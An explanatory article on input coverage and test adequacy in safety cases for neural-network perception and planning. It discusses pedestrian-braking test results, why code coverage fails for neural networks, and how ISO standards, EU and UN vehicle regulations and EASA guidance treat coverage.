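# Input coverage and test adequacy in safety cases for learned perception and planning

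## What is input coverage, and why does a safety case need it?

Input coverage is the share of a defined set of input conditions that the tests of a system have exercised. Engineers measure it for systems that meet more situations than anyone can try, among them cars and aircraft that perceive and plan with neural networks. It is one measure of test adequacy, the wider question of whether a set of tests is good enough to support the claim that rests on it. (Statisticians working on conformal prediction use the same word for something else: how often a predicted set of answers contains the true one.)

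A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the first global regulation for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, follows this approach. Such a safety case includes a claim like "the vehicle detects pedestrians in its operating conditions", with a test score as evidence. But the score holds only for the conditions tested.

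### A claim and the score under it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, rates systems that brake automatically for pedestrians. For years it had no night test. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that more than half of the first 23 vehicles tested at night earned a basic score or no credit. The Honda CR-V later did well at night and earned an "advanced" rating. The dummies in the night test wear black shirts and blue trousers.

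*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a later IIHS study that varied the pedestrian's clothing. An adult dummy crossed a track in front of three 2023 car models travelling at 25 mph, in four outfits and under three levels of crosswalk lighting. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars with their low beams on.

| Car and added lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
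|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern much like the one road workers wear. Safety engineers call such a pattern a triggering condition, meaning something in the world that exposes a weakness of the system and so leads to hazardous behaviour. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped short of the dummy in every run but one, so the task was possible.

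The Mazda's results show that conditions interact. More light helped when the dummy wore black, and the jacket helped when there was no added light, but the jacket at 20 lux gave a worse result than plain black. A tester who varied one condition at a time would have expected that combination to give the best result. Such interactions are why people who study coverage care about combinations of conditions.

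This is a small study, and IIHS does not know why the two systems struggled. But the American Automobile Association (AAA) found a similar spread in four other cars from 2024 and 2025 in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions and high-visibility clothing did no harm. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. AAA ran every test on straight, flat, dry asphalt, so its results don't support claims about rain or bends. Averages over real traffic can also hide differences between conditions. IIHS estimates that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have almost no effect on dark roads.

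"In its operating conditions" therefore needs a definition before anyone can test the claim. The usual definition is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD to include limits on environment, geography and time of day, along with traffic and road features that must be present or absent.

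Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian-braking system, and it is a good place to see how a claim comes down to numbers. SMIRK exists only in a simulator and has a deliberately tiny ODD on rural roads. Its top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned this into a requirement on the neural network, which must identify pedestrians whenever the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds, and then into targets:

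- 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 m;
- at most 7% missed within 50 m;
- in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 m missed in more than one of the five.

To support all this, the team produced 34 items of evidence using a University of York method, described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Even so, each percentage is an average over some collection of images. If the collection has no images of fog, an assessor can't use the 93% to support a claim about fog.

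### What goes in, what comes out, and who decides if it is right

Learned perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the description is usually a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, sort errors in the description into wrong states (a cyclist is moving faster than listed), wrong existence (a cyclist is missing from the list) and wrong class (a cyclist is listed as a pedestrian).

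*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) models the perception task as a function *T*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the set of possible inputs and *Y* the set of possible outputs. *T* returns the true answer for every input. The trained component is another function, *C*: *X* → *Y*, meant to approximate *T*, and a misperception is an input *x* for which *C*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*). A test compares *C* and *T* on a chosen *x*, but the safety claim is about every *x* that the vehicle may meet in its ODD. Input coverage attempts to describe how much of *X* the tested inputs reach.

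Missing a car 20 m ahead may be fatal, while missing one on the horizon may be harmless. Salay and colleagues criticize earlier safety cases for not connecting perception errors to the harm they cause. One template had a limit on crashes per million miles as its top-level claim and "correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images" as its lowest-level claim, with no argument linking the two. Input coverage addresses only whether the 87% was measured on the right images, so the safety case still needs a separate argument linking that figure to the crash limit.

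A learned planner takes the list of objects, usually with a map and a route, and outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds. A language-driven planner is built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. It takes images and text, such as a navigation instruction, and produces a driving decision or trajectory, often with written reasoning.

Every test of these systems needs a test oracle, the rule or reference used to decide whether an output is correct. For a detector, the oracle may be boxes that a person drew around the pedestrians, or data from a second, better set of sensors. In the IIHS tests, it was whether the car hit the dummy. Planner outputs are harder to judge because several trajectories can be acceptable in the same situation, and a human driver's choice is only one of them.

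Tests also differ in whether the system's output affects later inputs. A single-frame test presents one moment of sensor data and judges the output for that moment. An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data, possibly a long stretch of it, and the system's decisions do not change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the inputs that follow. If the car brakes late, for example, the pedestrian is nearer in the next image. Closed-loop tests and many open-loop tests use scenarios, which describe how a traffic situation develops over time. Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK's network on images and then the whole system in the simulator, because testing the network alone misses many safety violations.

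### Why code coverage does not carry over

Conventional software has had an answer to "did we test enough?" for decades, and it looks at the program instead of the world. Take four lines from an imaginary brake controller:

```
brake = False
if (pedestrian or cyclist) and closing:
    brake = True
apply(brake)
```

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every line. One test with a pedestrian and a closing gap is enough. Branch coverage, also known as decision coverage, requires the `if` to come out both ways, so it needs at least one more test in which the car does not brake. A tester could complete branch coverage with one test in which all three conditions (pedestrian, cyclist and closing gap) are true and another in which all three are false. These tests also give each condition both values. Yet if the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`, the program would pass both tests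 but never brake for a pedestrian unless a cyclist was also present.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by also requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough here.

| Test | pedestrian | cyclist | closing | brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
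| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pedestrian, tests 2 and 3 only in the cyclist, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the gap is closing. Test 1 catches the typing error. The full truth table would have eight rows, and the number doubles with each added condition, so NASA's guidance is to use MC/DC where running every row is impractical. The measures in DO-178C, aviation's software standard, include statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC.

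Now the core of a simple neural network, in the same style:

```
for W, b in layers:
    x = relu(W @ x + b)
return x
```

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights `W`, adds the offsets `b`, and replaces negative results with zero (`relu`). Every image takes the same path through these lines. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that almost any input image does so. Full code coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network behaves. The same image would still reach 100% if the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, because the weights determine the behaviour and the code only does the arithmetic that applies them.

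DO-178C also calls for tests that cover the requirements, which fails for trained models for a related reason. In ordinary avionics, engineers write detailed requirements for each piece of software, and testers work through them. *Toward Certification* proposes a development process in which the trained model takes the place of the detailed requirements, and concludes that nobody can demonstrate test coverage of requirements in that form.

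*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) considers applying MC/DC inside the network instead and finds that full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the activation function. With a smooth function such as `tanh`, it is trivial because there are no decisions to cover. With `relu`, each artificial neuron in effect contains an `if` that checks whether its sum is positive, and a network has far too many of these to cover in combination.

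I think the paper's other objection is more important, and it explains why code coverage worked. A programmer wrote the condition `closing` because it means something on the road, so a tester who covers it also divides up the situations the car can meet. In a trained network, the conditions come from training rather than from a programmer, and a neuron need not stand for anything a tester could name.

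### Three spaces that share one word

"We covered 95% of the inputs" can refer to three different things, and the sentence is useless until its author picks one.

The network's input is the raw sensor values from the camera, one or more numbers per pixel. Some researchers have divided the space of possible inputs into boxes and counted the boxes their tests hit. Most points in this space are visual noise that no camera on a road will ever produce.

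Described conditions are conditions that people write down, such as night, light rain, or a cyclist crossing 20 m ahead. Each dimension along which they vary, such as lighting, is a factor, and each factor is divided into a finite set of values. A cell is a combination of one value from each factor. This description is coarse, because countless different images fit into one cell. But engineers write operational design domains (ODDs) in these terms, and an assessor can read a list of cells and notice that snow is missing.

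Internal representations are the activations of the network's neurons as it processes an image. Neuron coverage and similar measures are based on these activations. Whether these measures find faults is an empirical question that needs separate discussion.

Coverage in one space implies little about coverage in the others. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart from a moving car can differ in nearly every pixel and still fall in the same cell. A child's head appearing above the bonnet of a parked van alters only a few hundred pixels, but it changes the condition that matters most for safety. Vehicle safety cases are mostly based on described conditions, and "input coverage" without qualification means coverage of those conditions.

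### Tried, in proportion, and correct

Even in one space, coverage is easily confused with two other properties of a test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who promises a customer in Germany a classifier that tells dogs from cats with 90% accuracy. The classifier correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers check the promise with 1,000 pictures each. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures (900 × 95% + 100 × 85%) / 1,000 = 94%, and accepts the system. The other uses 900 dogs and 100 cats, measures 86%, and rejects it. With dogs and cats in the ratio Wiesbrock gives for Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7%.

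Both testers tried both animals, so both had complete coverage. Correctness for each animal was also the same. Their tests differed in representativeness, which is how closely the distribution of the test data matches the distribution met in operation. Wiesbrock concludes that tests of learned systems must be both complete and representative, and he criticises methods that pick combinations evenly, because the system will not meet an even spread.

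Wiesbrock is right about the overall failure rate, but a perfectly proportioned test set can miss safety problems in rare conditions. It might contain only a handful of road workers in reflective strips at night, or none, which is too few to expose the Honda's problem. One way around this, based on Wiesbrock's own arithmetic, is to measure each condition separately and then weight the results by how often the condition occurs. This works only for conditions that have been tested, because an untested condition has no result to weight, however good the traffic statistics are.

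### Ten factors

Suppose the engineers of an automated car describe its surroundings and speed with ten factors, each with four possible values. A real list would be much longer.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road type | motorway, rural road, main urban street, residential street |
| Lighting | daylight, dusk or dawn, night with street lamps, night without |
| Precipitation | none, light rain, heavy rain, snow |
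| Road surface | dry, wet, snow-covered, icy |
| Traffic density | empty, light, dense, stop-and-go |
| Type of nearest road user | pedestrian, cyclist, car, lorry |
| Its distance | under 10 m, 10–30 m, 30–80 m, over 80 m |
| Its relative motion | approaching, moving away, crossing, keeping its distance |
| Its occlusion | none, less than half, more than half, almost complete |
| Own speed | under 30 km/h, 30–60 km/h, 60–100 km/h, over 100 km/h |

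One cell of this description is a residential street at night with street lamps, no rain, a dry surface, light traffic, and a pedestrian crossing 10–30 m ahead in full view of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The cell counts as covered if the tests include that situation once. Clothing is not among the ten factors, so a single test using a dummy in a black shirt would cover the cell.

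## What do safety standards and regulations count as adequate coverage?

None of the main standards and regulations specifies how finely to divide the conditions or what share of the resulting combinations to test. Most leave the manufacturer to choose a measure of coverage and defend it to another party. They differ in what the manufacturer has to cover, how they treat combinations of conditions, and who must be convinced.

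Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires them, whereas a vehicle must meet regulations before it can go on sale. Regulations can also rely on standards. For example, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires assessors to be competent in two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, an early version of today's ISO 21448.

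### Standards for faults, weaknesses and test scenarios

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D. The level determines how strongly the standard recommends each common measure of code coverage.

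| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Branch coverage | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

The standard sets no minimum percentage for code coverage, but a team whose coverage is too low has to add tests or justify the gap. Almost any image runs all of a network's code, so a perception network could reach high code coverage and still miss every pedestrian.

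ISO 21448 addresses that problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. The Honda that did not slow for reflective strips is an example, assuming nothing in the car was faulty. Khan explains in a conference paper how the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by how safe they are and how much engineers know about them.

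| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The goal is to assess Areas 2 and 3 and reach an acceptable level of risk in both. For Area 2, engineers can list triggering conditions, test the system in each, and then improve the system or restrict its ODD. Reflective strips at night belong on that list now that IIHS has published its results.

Input coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have reached. There is no list of what Area 3 contains, so coverage can be calculated only for the known part. A team can only search Area 3, for instance by driving in varied traffic or simulating random variations, and then argue from what it finds that the remaining risk is low enough. The developer sets the acceptance criteria and has to justify them.

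ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI in road vehicles, extends both standards to machine learning. Developers define the AI component's input space and derive data requirements from the safety requirements. For example, if the component has to detect pedestrians at night, a team might require a minimum number of night images for each type of clothing. The team chooses the clothing types and the minimum itself, and has to defend those choices in the safety argument.

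ISO 34502 is one of two further ISO standards that deal with scenarios. According to ASN's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it describes a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios during product development. It applies only to limited-access highways, so it is a poor basis for assessing a city taxi, and it excludes misuse and the interface between people and the vehicle.

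ISO 34505 comes closer to the question of coverage. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), the catalogue entry of the British standards body, gives its publication date as 30 June 2025. The scope in BSI's preview includes methods for turning a scenario into a test case, with an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. It also names three things to cover:

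- functional and technical requirements;
- the operational domain;
- test criteria.

A test suite that exercises every requirement only on a dry road by day covers all the requirements but little of the domain. The standard also includes methods for optimising a set of prioritised tests, using criteria that include frequency, criticality and complexity. Cutting low-priority tests saves money but is likely to remove rare combinations first. ISO sells both documents, so the public can read their scopes for free but must pay to read their definitions of coverage.

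UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists many topics that the argument has to address, including the operational design domain (ODD), and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set pass/fail criteria for performance or an acceptable level of risk. An assessor can therefore object that a safety case ignores snow, but the standard doesn't specify how many snow tests would be enough.

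### What EU law fixes and what it leaves open

Regulation 2022/1426 is more specific, because it contains a minimum list of scenarios. The manufacturer must use every listed scenario that is relevant to the vehicle's ODD, and has to document and justify any departure from the listed parameters. One scenario is the cut-in, in which another road user moves into the automated vehicle's lane. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

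TTC = *v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the other road user, *β* is its maximum braking deceleration, *ρ* is the time it needs to start braking and *τ* is the time it needs to reach full braking. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation assumes *β* = 6 m/s², *ρ* = 0.1 s and *τ* = 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 s. If passengers are standing, the vehicle can't brake as hard for another vehicle cutting in, and the limit rises to 3.63 s. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

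That single line covers every closing speed, and vehicles have to satisfy it in all environmental conditions, so no finite set of tests can check it everywhere. The regulation therefore requires tests of only some combinations of parameters, although its pass/fail criteria are meant to extend to all safety-relevant combinations in the approved operating range. These parameters include speed, brightness, curve radius and number of lanes. For untested conditions in the ODD, the manufacturer has to demonstrate to the authority that the vehicle is still under safe control.

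The list is also a minimum. Manufacturers must generate more scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and an appendix explains how. Manufacturers start from the objects in the ODD and the events those objects take part in. The example table has ten events for vehicles, three for pedestrians and six for cyclists, and also covers animals, debris and shopping carts. The objects, events and their possible interactions make up the nominal scenarios, meaning ordinary driving. Manufacturers can then combine these with descriptions of the infrastructure, weather and visibility, and add extreme values to obtain critical scenarios. The values shouldn't be limited to those already found in accident or traffic databases.

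The appendix encourages testing combinations of conditions but doesn't specify how many to vary together. A manufacturer who pairs each event with each type of weather has followed the advice, as has one who also varies the lighting, the road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, at far greater expense.

The authority that approves the vehicle, or a technical service acting for it, judges coverage in three places:

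- When it inspects the manufacturer's validation results, it *may* analyse the coverage of the tests and set minimum thresholds for various metrics.
- When it makes spot checks of the safety concept, it checks that the validation plans are robust enough, for example through "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios.
- When it selects combinations of parameters for its own tests, such as speed, type of target and lane curvature, the tests must provide "sufficient test coverage" of all scenarios, parameters and environmental influences.

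None of these provisions contains a percentage. The first lets the authority decide whether to use a threshold at all, although the report template for technical services has a line for reviewing coverage and thresholds. The template for the results attached to the approval certificate has no such line. It lists the selected scenarios and the reasons for choosing them, so someone who sees only the certificate could learn which scenarios the testers used but not how much of the ODD those scenarios cover.

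"Sufficient" coverage of all environmental influences also sounds stricter than the tests listed under it. The collision-avoidance tests have fourteen entries, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h in the presence of objects such as a ball or a shopping bag. None specifies street lighting or clothing. A general provision requires testing under different environmental conditions within the ODD, so an authority could add a night test with a dummy in reflective strips, but only if someone thought of it.

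In a footnote, the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative risk criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Even with no deaths, showing this rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running continuously. This is one reason to test selected scenarios as well. The regulation requires the manufacturer to show both that the vehicle does not increase overall risk compared with manual driving and that it does not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. An appendix to guidance from the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service) discusses these safety targets and how scenario-based testing relates to other ways of demonstrating safety.

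The French transport ministry's infrastructure and transport directorate, DGITM (2025), acknowledges that a finite list of scenarios could contradict the aim of covering the widest range of possibilities. It therefore writes scenarios at a very general level, so that each one stands for many situations, and goes beyond collisions between two vehicles. General scenarios make the list easier to complete, but each scenario marked as covered then represents a larger and more varied set of conditions.

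A small ODD allows much more detailed requirements. Since 2022, EU rules for driverless vehicles have relied on a small-series scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In return, it added tests designed for car parks. One test places a small object in the car's path at whichever of eight positions apply, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp, and behind a curve on a ramp. The last of these combines two factors, and the regulator specified that combination by hand.

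The test object is a weak point because the manufacturer specifies its size. It represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to, so a system that cannot detect a crawling child could in principle be tested with a larger dummy. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can require further scenarios, so it could object, but a table showing all eight positions covered would not reveal the problem.

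### "Reasonable coverage" in the new UN rules

In June 2026, the United Nations vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for two closely aligned texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor does so under the GTR.

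The June vote did not put either text into force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft UN Regulation to governments on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, probably in late January 2027. As of October 2026, countries can still object.

On 24 June, twelve parties to the other agreement, including the United States, China, Japan and the EU, voted to add the GTR to its global registry, with three abstentions, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the drafting of vehicle rules. Countries still have to put the GTR into national law. Each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of a GTR, and must tell WP.29 why if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026),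 a notice from the US road safety agency.

Both texts require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, which is how UN News (2026) describes the standard for the UN Regulation. Neither reduces this to a single test score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the GTR's safety-case approach with a "single, bright-line performance metric". In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

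Coverage matters a great deal in such a system, because the assessor has no universal test to fall back on. The most detailed public account of the coverage provisions comes from a company that sells software for measuring coverage, in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The company has an interest in making the rules sound demanding, but its quotations from the regulation are specific. On its account, the manufacturer has to:

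- describe how it identifies and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and failures;
- explain how the selected scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries";
- state the methodology, metrics and targets it used to decide what is reasonable.

These passages do not define "reasonable" numerically. The third duty is meant to make up for that by giving the assessor a stated metric and target to challenge, but how much it helps depends on the metric. Suppose the manufacturer of the ten-factor car counts how many of the forty individual values appear in at least one test, with a target of 100%. Four tests are enough if each uses a different value of every factor. The manufacturer would then have a method, a metric and a fully met target with only four cells covered, and an assessor who looked only at the percentage would learn almost nothing about the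 coverage.

The UN text lets each manufacturer choose its coverage metrics, so two companies could report figures that aren't comparable. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) starts from the requirement that test scenarios adequately cover the ODD and proposes metrics for collections of scenarios.

The word "boundaries" adds test conditions that an ordinary list of cells leaves out. If a vehicle's ODD allows light rain but not heavy rain, its tests must also include rain close to the limit and beyond it. Beyond the limit, the vehicle should recognise that it has left its ODD and begin a safe fallback. If it doesn't notice the change, it has failed to keep to its ODD, even if it drives well in heavy rain.

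Assessors also judge the three kinds of testing (simulation, test track and public road) together. Foretellix quotes a requirement that their combined coverage be sufficient to support the claims in the safety case. This is sensible because testers can't stage large numbers of near-collisions on public roads. But a combined figure doesn't show how much of the coverage comes from simulation alone. If simulation covers 9,000 cells and physical tests cover 200 of the same ones, the total is 9,000, and 8,800 of those depend entirely on how faithfully the simulator reproduces rain, glare or a reflective jacket. The UN rules have credibility criteria for virtual tools for this reason. A useful report would break the total down by type of test.

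The UN regulation allows a manufacturer to measure coverage by the scenarios that go into a test and by the competencies that the vehicle demonstrates, such as changing lanes safely or responding to a cyclist. If a pedestrian steps out near a junction when the car has already stopped for a red light, the test covers the pedestrian scenario but does not show that the car can yield to a pedestrian. Foretellix advises manufacturers to measure both kinds of coverage.

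The company also calls No. 185 the first regulation to require proof of ODD coverage for certification, but EU law has required "sufficient test coverage" since 2022. The requirement to document a metric and a target does seem new, because the EU text leaves thresholds optional.

Measuring coverage requires first deciding what to include. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the UN definition of "other road user" should include animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts saw animals as already relevant, since one annex describes their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question to a July meeting. Changing one definition could enlarge the set of conditions a manufacturer must consider without changing the coverage percentage it must reach.

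### Guidance that may arrive after the rules

A separate guidance and interpretation document is meant to explain the UN requirements to manufacturers and authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a draft that sets the regulatory text in a table beside explanations and examples. The draft adds no obligations, but its explanations have considerable influence because the requirements use loose terms such as "reasonable".

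Experts reviewed the draft guidance in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists the next steps as discussion at WP.29 in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If the UN Regulation is not delayed, it will therefore enter into force about two months before its guidance is final. Some countries wanted the guidance sooner, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their national consultations.

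The European Commission has proposed an explanation of the provision on combined coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could evaluate coverage on four items and the way they depend on one another:

- the operational environment;
- behavioural competencies;
- types or categories of scenario;
- compliance with the rules of the road.

According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage. For example, a car could follow a lorry through rain, snow, fog and darkness, covering every environment in its ODD but showing only one competency. Another car could overtake, merge and yield, but only on a sunny afternoon. Their combined records would look complete for both environments and competencies, even though neither car had yielded to anyone in fog. The reference to dependence between the items is therefore the most valuable part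 of the proposal, but the summary does not specify how an assessor should measure that dependence.

Another Commission proposal of the same date moves away from fixed quantities. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the overall number, since the right variety depends on the use and the ODD. A parking shuttle and a city taxi, for example, need different numbers of tests. The revision also removed references to statistical methods for determining sample size, so two assessors may accept very different numbers for the same vehicle.

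Assessors could limit that variation by looking for gaps themselves. In April 2026, SAE International, an engineering association, proposed that an assessor could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor could also vary a test's initial conditions or environmental assumptions, within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. A further Commission proposal on GlobalAutoRegs covers confirmatory tests, which the assessor carries out after reading the safety case. It would let the assessor select scenarios from the claims in the safety case and run them in simulation if the tools are suitable. Under Regulation 2022/1426, by contrast, simulation cannot replace the physical tests on the minimum list.

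These proposals would have the assessor help define coverage. That seems right, because a manufacturer's own scenario list is unlikely to include conditions its engineers did not think of. But it also makes the result depend on the assessor's imagination and budget.

### Aviation and the word "complete"

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a stronger word, "complete". Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper, calls for training and test data to be both complete and representative, the two properties that Wiesbrock separated in his cats-and-dogs example. EASA considers a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD.

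Two objectives in the concept paper require the applicant to check this work. DM-08 calls for verifying the data to confirm that the ODD and the data sets used to train and test the model are appropriate. LM-16 calls for confirming that the verification of the trained model, including testing and analysis, is complete.

One way to assess completeness is to divide the ODD into hypercubes, or cells, and check that each one contains data. For a camera system that recognises a runway during the approach, the dimensions could be the camera's distance, height and sideways offset from the runway. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 1,000 hypercubes. If ten of them contain no data, the applicant can identify those ten and either collect the missing images or reduce the ODD so that the aircraft may not use the system there. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have developed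 a method for demonstrating completeness in this way.

A vehicle manufacturer under the UN rules could also find ten empty cells. Because those rules require "reasonable" coverage, it could leave the cells empty if it had a good enough argument, such as that they are not reasonably foreseeable or that other tests make up for them. Under a requirement for "complete" coverage, every empty region of the ODD counts as a gap to close.

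The difference is smaller in practice than the wording suggests, because EASA defines completeness as *sufficient* coverage of the whole ODD, and the applicant's own data requirements define what is sufficient. The applicant also chooses the parameters and the intervals. If it divides distance, height and offset into two intervals each, the same approach has only eight hypercubes, and a few flights may fill them all. If it leaves out sunlight as a parameter, adding more hypercubes won't show that every image was taken on a cloudy day.

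EASA's Levels 1 and 2 cover systems that assist people or work with them, so a human crew remains involved, whereas the road regulations apply to vehicles that may have no driver. The road regulations use the looser wording even though there may be no human to correct a mistake, partly because public roads present many more conditions than a runway approach.

EASA has supported research into how applicants could meet its expectations. The MLEAP project examined methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data, along with generalisation and robustness. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace also produced the ForMuLA report on formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of individual tests. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. Unlike sampling, a successful proof can cover every point in a region of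 inputs, for example by showing that small changes in the input never cause a large change in the output. But the proof covers only that property, so the network's estimates could still be wrong throughout the region.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA began to turn this work into formal rules in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

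### An argued target, but no fixed share

These documents do not appear to fix a share of input combinations that must be covered, though it is less clear that they all require an argued metric and target. Neither the coverage provisions in the EU regulation nor the passages that Foretellix quotes from the UN text set such a share. EASA's term "complete" comes closest, since it applies to the whole ODD, but the applicant divides the ODD into cells and decides how much data each one needs.

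EU law makes coverage thresholds optional and relies more on a list of mandatory scenarios with exact speeds and times. ISO 26262 names specific coverage metrics, but they apply to code. Under ISO 21448, developers argue mainly for a target level of remaining risk, which can stay too high even when the tests cover every known condition.

| Document | What to cover | Combinations of conditions | Number | Who judges |
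|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Program code and requirements | Combinations inside program decisions, through MC/DC | No percentage; recommendations by ASIL | Manufacturer and safety assessor |
| ISO 21448 | Known hazardous scenarios and triggering conditions, plus a search for unknown ones | Part of the analysis; no fixed share | Developer sets the risk target | Developer and its assessors |
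| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Defined input space and data requirements | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer and its assessors |
| ISO 34502 | Scenarios on limited-access highways | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope |
| ISO 34505:2025 | Requirements, operational domain and test criteria | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope |
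| UL 4600 | Topics in the safety case, including the ODD | Manufacturer argues the choice | No pass/fail threshold | Independent assessor |
| EU 2022/1426 | Minimum scenarios and reasonably foreseeable critical situations | Authority selects combinations for its tests | Optional coverage thresholds; indicative risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Type-approval authority or technical service |
| UN No. 185 and the GTR | ODD and its boundaries, through scenarios and competencies | Manufacturer explains how it explores the parameters | Manufacturer states metrics and targets | Type-approval authority or designated assessor |
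| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Entire ODD, with complete and representative data | Hypercubes as one method | Applicant defines what is sufficient | EASA |

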